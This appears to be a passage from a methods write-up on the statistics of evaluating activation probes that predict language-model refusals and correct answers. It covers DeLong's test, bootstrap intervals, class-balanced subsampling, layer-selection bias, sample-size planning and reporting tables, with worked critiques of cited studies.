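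When the scores are available, DeLong's method is better than either shortcut. For each refusal, it calculates the share of non-refusals that score lower, and for each non-refusal, the share of refusals that score higher. The variance of the AUROC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of refusals, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of non-refusals.

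In the earlier eight-prompt example, where the AUROC is 0.733, the shares are 1, 0.8 and 0.4 for the refusals, and 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1 for the answered prompts. The standard error is 0.216, so the usual interval runs from 0.31 to 1.16, which is above the maximum AUROC of 1. Calculating the interval on the log odds of the AUROC and converting back gives 0.24 to 0.96. In simulations, *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found that using this standard error with the log-odds conversion gives accurate intervals with as few as about 60 cases in total.

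### Choosing a test

DeLong's test compares two classifiers on the same cases. It divides the difference between their AUROCs by:

√(variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × covariance)

The covariance is usually positive, because prompts that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for the other. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 and the correlation between them is 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.027, compared with 0.042 for classifiers tested on separate prompts. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) introduced a correction of this kind for studies in which radiologists read the same scans in two ways.

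DeLong's test suits a comparison between a probe and a prompt-only baseline on one language model, since both predict the same labels. In its usual form it can't compare probes on two language models, because a prompt may be a refusal for one and an answer for the other. A bootstrap over prompts can:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. For each drawn prompt, take both models' labels and both probes' scores.
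3. Calculate the two AUROCs and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

If the prompts come in groups, such as paraphrases of one request or questions from one template, the researcher should draw whole groups. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) lists ignoring such structure as a common flaw in medical image analysis, where one patient may supply several images. The problem also affects ConfabQA, where an automated audit of the 400 unverified recent questions flagged 63 groups of near-duplicates.

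This bootstrap keeps the trained probes fixed, so it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. Refitting the probes on each bootstrap sample also includes the uncertainty from training, but all copies of a prompt must then stay in the same cross-validation fold so that the probes aren't tested on prompts they were trained on.

Bootstrapping cannot make up for a lack of cases. Banks have the same problem when they test credit scores. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) notes that a typical corporate lending portfolio has at most 1,000 borrowers, of whom fewer than 20 may default in a year.

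It therefore helps to calculate in advance how many prompts a study needs. A common rule of thumb in medicine is to have at least 100 cases in each class, while Grolleau and colleagues recommend a 95% interval no wider than 0.1. By their formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 needs about 160 prompts to achieve that width if the model refuses half of them, but about 2,340 if it refuses 1.7%. Kazei's PopQA data for Qwen3-1.7B, with 2,264 replies and 39 refusals, come close to that second number. At the same refusal rate, the rule of thumb would require about 5,900 prompts.

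### A ranking based on five correct answers

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, compared four ways of detecting wrong answers on two small models, compressed as they would be for use on a phone or laptop. One detector uses the model's own output probabilities. The others sample five more answers and check how far they agree in wording, agree in meaning, or contradict the original answer. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions. The automatic grader accepted only 12 of Llama's answers and five of Qwen's. These are the AUROCs with their 95% bootstrap intervals:

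| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output probabilities | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Agreement in wording | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |
| Contradictions | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |

Mittal and Mittal conclude that the detectors' ranking reverses between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But four detectors can be ordered in only 24 ways, and four of those orderings give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would differ this much one time in six.

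The intervals within each model also overlap, but a paired test might still find a real difference because the detectors scored the same answers. Agreement in wording scores 0.145 higher than agreement in meaning on Llama and 0.019 lower on Qwen. Showing that the ranking reverses would require both differences to be distinguishable from zero, and five correct answers are far too few to establish a difference of 0.019.

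Qwen's intervals are mostly narrower than Llama's, although they are based on fewer correct answers. Qwen's interval for the detector that uses output probabilities is 0.13 wide, whereas Newcombe's formula gives about 0.30. A bootstrap can only reuse the same five correct answers, so it probably understates the uncertainty here.

The number of correct answers is doubtful. In Kazei's study, the uncompressed Llama 3.2 3B answered 44.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 6% for the compressed model here. Compression seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. The two studies graded answers differently, and the stricter grader may have rejected many correct answers because of their wording.

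### Class-balanced subsamples

One way to compare models with different refusal rates is to test each on equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals, which makes the majority-class baseline 50% for every model. For each comparison, Kazei drew 30 such samples at random, with as many cases per class as the rarer class allowed, up to 400, and refitted the probe and the text classifiers on every sample.

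The range of the 30 results is not a confidence interval. Below the limit of 400, every sample contains all the cases from the rarer class, so only the cases from the more common class differ between samples. If the two classes were the same size, every sample would be the whole data set, and the range would shrink almost to nothing even with only 20 cases in each class.

Two of Kazei's results for Llama show the difference this can make. Both are for probes that predict correct answers on ConfabQA. The sample for all the older questions had 57 cases per class, and the sample for the obscure ones had 38.

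| Questions | Average margin over the best text classifier | Range over 30 samples | 95% interval from a bootstrap over questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All older questions | 11.4 points | 5.2 to 19.5 | −2.0 to 8.5 |
| Obscure questions | 12.3 points | 2.7 to 23.7 | −3.3 to 11.8 |

The bootstrap intervals for both margins include zero, although the margins look clearly positive from the ranges. The bootstrap used a single layer and only the word-count classifier as its baseline, so part of this discrepancy may come from the method. Kazei therefore treats the margins as point estimates rather than established results.

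Balancing the classes within each model also leaves different models' probes with unequal amounts of training data. On PopQA, Llama's refusal probe had 297 cases per class and Qwen's had 39. With five-fold cross-validation, each Llama probe trained on about 475 prompts and each Qwen probe on about 62. Cutting Llama's samples to 39 cases per class would show how much of the difference between the probes comes from the amount of data.

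### Picking the best layer

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the one that does best on the test prompts, so the reported score is too high on average.

If 29 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about two standard errors above its true accuracy. That is nearly 3 points for a probe with 89% accuracy on 549 prompts, and about 8 points for one with 86% accuracy on 78 prompts. The real bias is much smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and make similar errors.

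In Kazei's check with shuffled labels, selection alone produced an average margin of 0.6 points over the word-count classifier, with a 95th percentile of 1.3 points. Llama's correctness probe had a margin of 0.94 points on the whole of ConfabQA. Its range over the 30 balanced samples excluded zero, but selection alone could produce a margin that large.

The bias is larger on small test sets, so 1.3 points is not a suitable cut-off for Qwen's 39 refusals on PopQA. It also tends to grow with the number of layers, which favours deeper models. Researchers can remove the bias by choosing the layer on the training prompts within each round of cross-validation, or by fixing the layer in advance, for example at two thirds of the model's depth.

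### What to put in the table

A comparison between models is easiest to check when the same items appear for each one:

| Item | Reason for including it |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts and their source | Borderline prompts lower the scores, and prompts from shared templates make the sample effectively smaller. |
| Refusals and non-refusals | The smaller number largely determines the margin of error. |
| Label rule and judge error | The definition of refusal changes the labels, and the judge may make more errors on one model than on another. |
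| Threshold and layer, and the data used to choose them | Choosing either on test prompts inflates the scores. |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Readers can apply their own weights to the two kinds of error. |
| Balanced accuracy, with an interval | Its baseline is 0.5 for every model. |
| AUROC, with an interval | It separates a poor ranking from a poor threshold. |
| Majority-class and prompt-only baselines | They give the scores available without the activations. |
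| Precision at a stated refusal rate | It is the share of alarms that would be correct, and is comparable only if the rate is the same for all models. |

If the test combines several prompt sets, the table should also have the scores within each set.

The next table lists these items for Kazei's refusal probes on ConfabQA. The intervals, the precision and the bounds on balanced accuracy are calculated from the published figures.

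| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed questions | 549 | 534 | 544 |
| Refusals | 147 | about 248 | about 500 |
| Wrong answers | 402 | about 286 | about 44 |
| Judge | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Refusals that a second grader called wrong answers | 38 of 147 | not measured | not measured |
| Threshold | 0.5 (default) | 0.5 (default) | 0.5 (default) |
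| Layer, chosen on the test parts | 28 | 19 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 83.0% (76% to 88%) | not reported | not reported |
| Specificity | 91.8% (89% to 94%) | not reported | not reported |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.874 (0.84 to 0.91) | between 0.83 and 0.85 | between 0.74 and 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.944 (0.92 to 0.97) | not reported | not reported |
| Probe accuracy | 89.4% | 83.9% | 95.8% |
| Majority-class accuracy | 73.2% | 53.6% | 91.9% |
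| Word-count classifier accuracy | 82.0% | 67.6% | 93.6% |
| Precision at a 10% refusal rate | 53% | cannot be calculated | cannot be calculated |

The bounds for Gemma and Llama come from assigning all of a probe's errors to one class or the other, and they leave out sampling error. Gemma's bounds are close together because its classes are nearly equal in size. Llama's bounds are so far apart that its probe could be the best or the worst of the three. The table doesn't show whether Llama's refusals are easier or harder to predict than the other models'.

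The Qwen probe's balanced accuracy appears to be 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the Gemma probe's. The standard error of the difference is about 0.023 if the two results are independent, so the evidence is weak. AUROC might show whether the Gemma probe ranks questions less well or merely has a worse threshold, but Kazei reports it only for Qwen.

Possible errors by the judge also make it harder to compare models. The second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search, disagreed with the judge on about a quarter of Qwen's refusals, usually because it classed the reply as a fabrication and the judge had classed it as cautious. If Gemini were right each time and the judge's errors were unrelated to the probe's scores, correcting for label errors would put the Qwen probe's true balanced accuracy above 1, which is impossible, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. Nobody has regraded the original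 Gemma and Llama replies, so the judge's errors could differ between the models.

The table does support one comparison between the models, since the probe beats the word-count classifier by 16.3 points of accuracy on Gemma and by only 7.4 on Qwen. The standard error of this 8.9-point difference is at most about 3.7 points, assuming that the questions and the two models' results are independent. It reaches that maximum if the probe and the classifier never miss the same question. But the word-count classifier also makes more errors on Gemma, so the probe has more to correct, and its larger margin does not show that Gemma's activations contain more information about refusal.

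Kazei has released the code, so anyone could rerun the probes and fill in most of the missing cells. Measuring the judge's errors on Gemma and Llama would require new labels.

### Four common claims and the evidence they need

The claim that probes work better on model A than on model B needs a bootstrap interval for the difference in AUROC that excludes zero, computed on the same prompts for both models. Researchers should train the probes on equal numbers of examples in each class, choose the layers without using the test prompts, and check the judge's labels on both models. Even then, A's refusals may simply be easier to predict, and matching the prompts by difficulty could help test this. Studies of many models also need to allow for the number of comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about two would appear to differ by chance.

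To claim that a probe works equally well on both models, a researcher should decide in advance the largest difference in AUROC that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. For a limit of 0.05 and AUROCs near 0.90, this requires about 160 refusals and 160 non-refusals per model on separate prompts, even if the observed difference is zero. A test that finds no significant difference is not enough, because a small study can easily miss a real one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 with 80% probability requires 176 positive and 176 negative cases per classifier, using separate cases for each and a one-sided test.

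A paper that claims model A's activations contain more information about A's refusals than model B's activations do about B's needs to compare the two probes' margins over a strong prompt-only baseline, measured in balanced accuracy or AUROC, and report an interval for the difference between those margins. A probe trained on another model's activations to predict A's refusals would be a more demanding baseline.

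The claim that "refusals are easier to predict in Llama models than in Qwen models" is about families, so testing it requires several models from each family and a comparison of the difference between families with the variation within them. Adding prompts makes each model's score more precise but gives no information about other models in the family. Kazei made part of this comparison for probes that predict correct answers on PopQA, using two Qwen models and one Llama model. The probes beat the best text classifier by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama model's size is between those of the two Qwen models, so size is an unlikely explanation for its larger margin, but one Llama model isn't enough to tell whether others would also have a larger margin.
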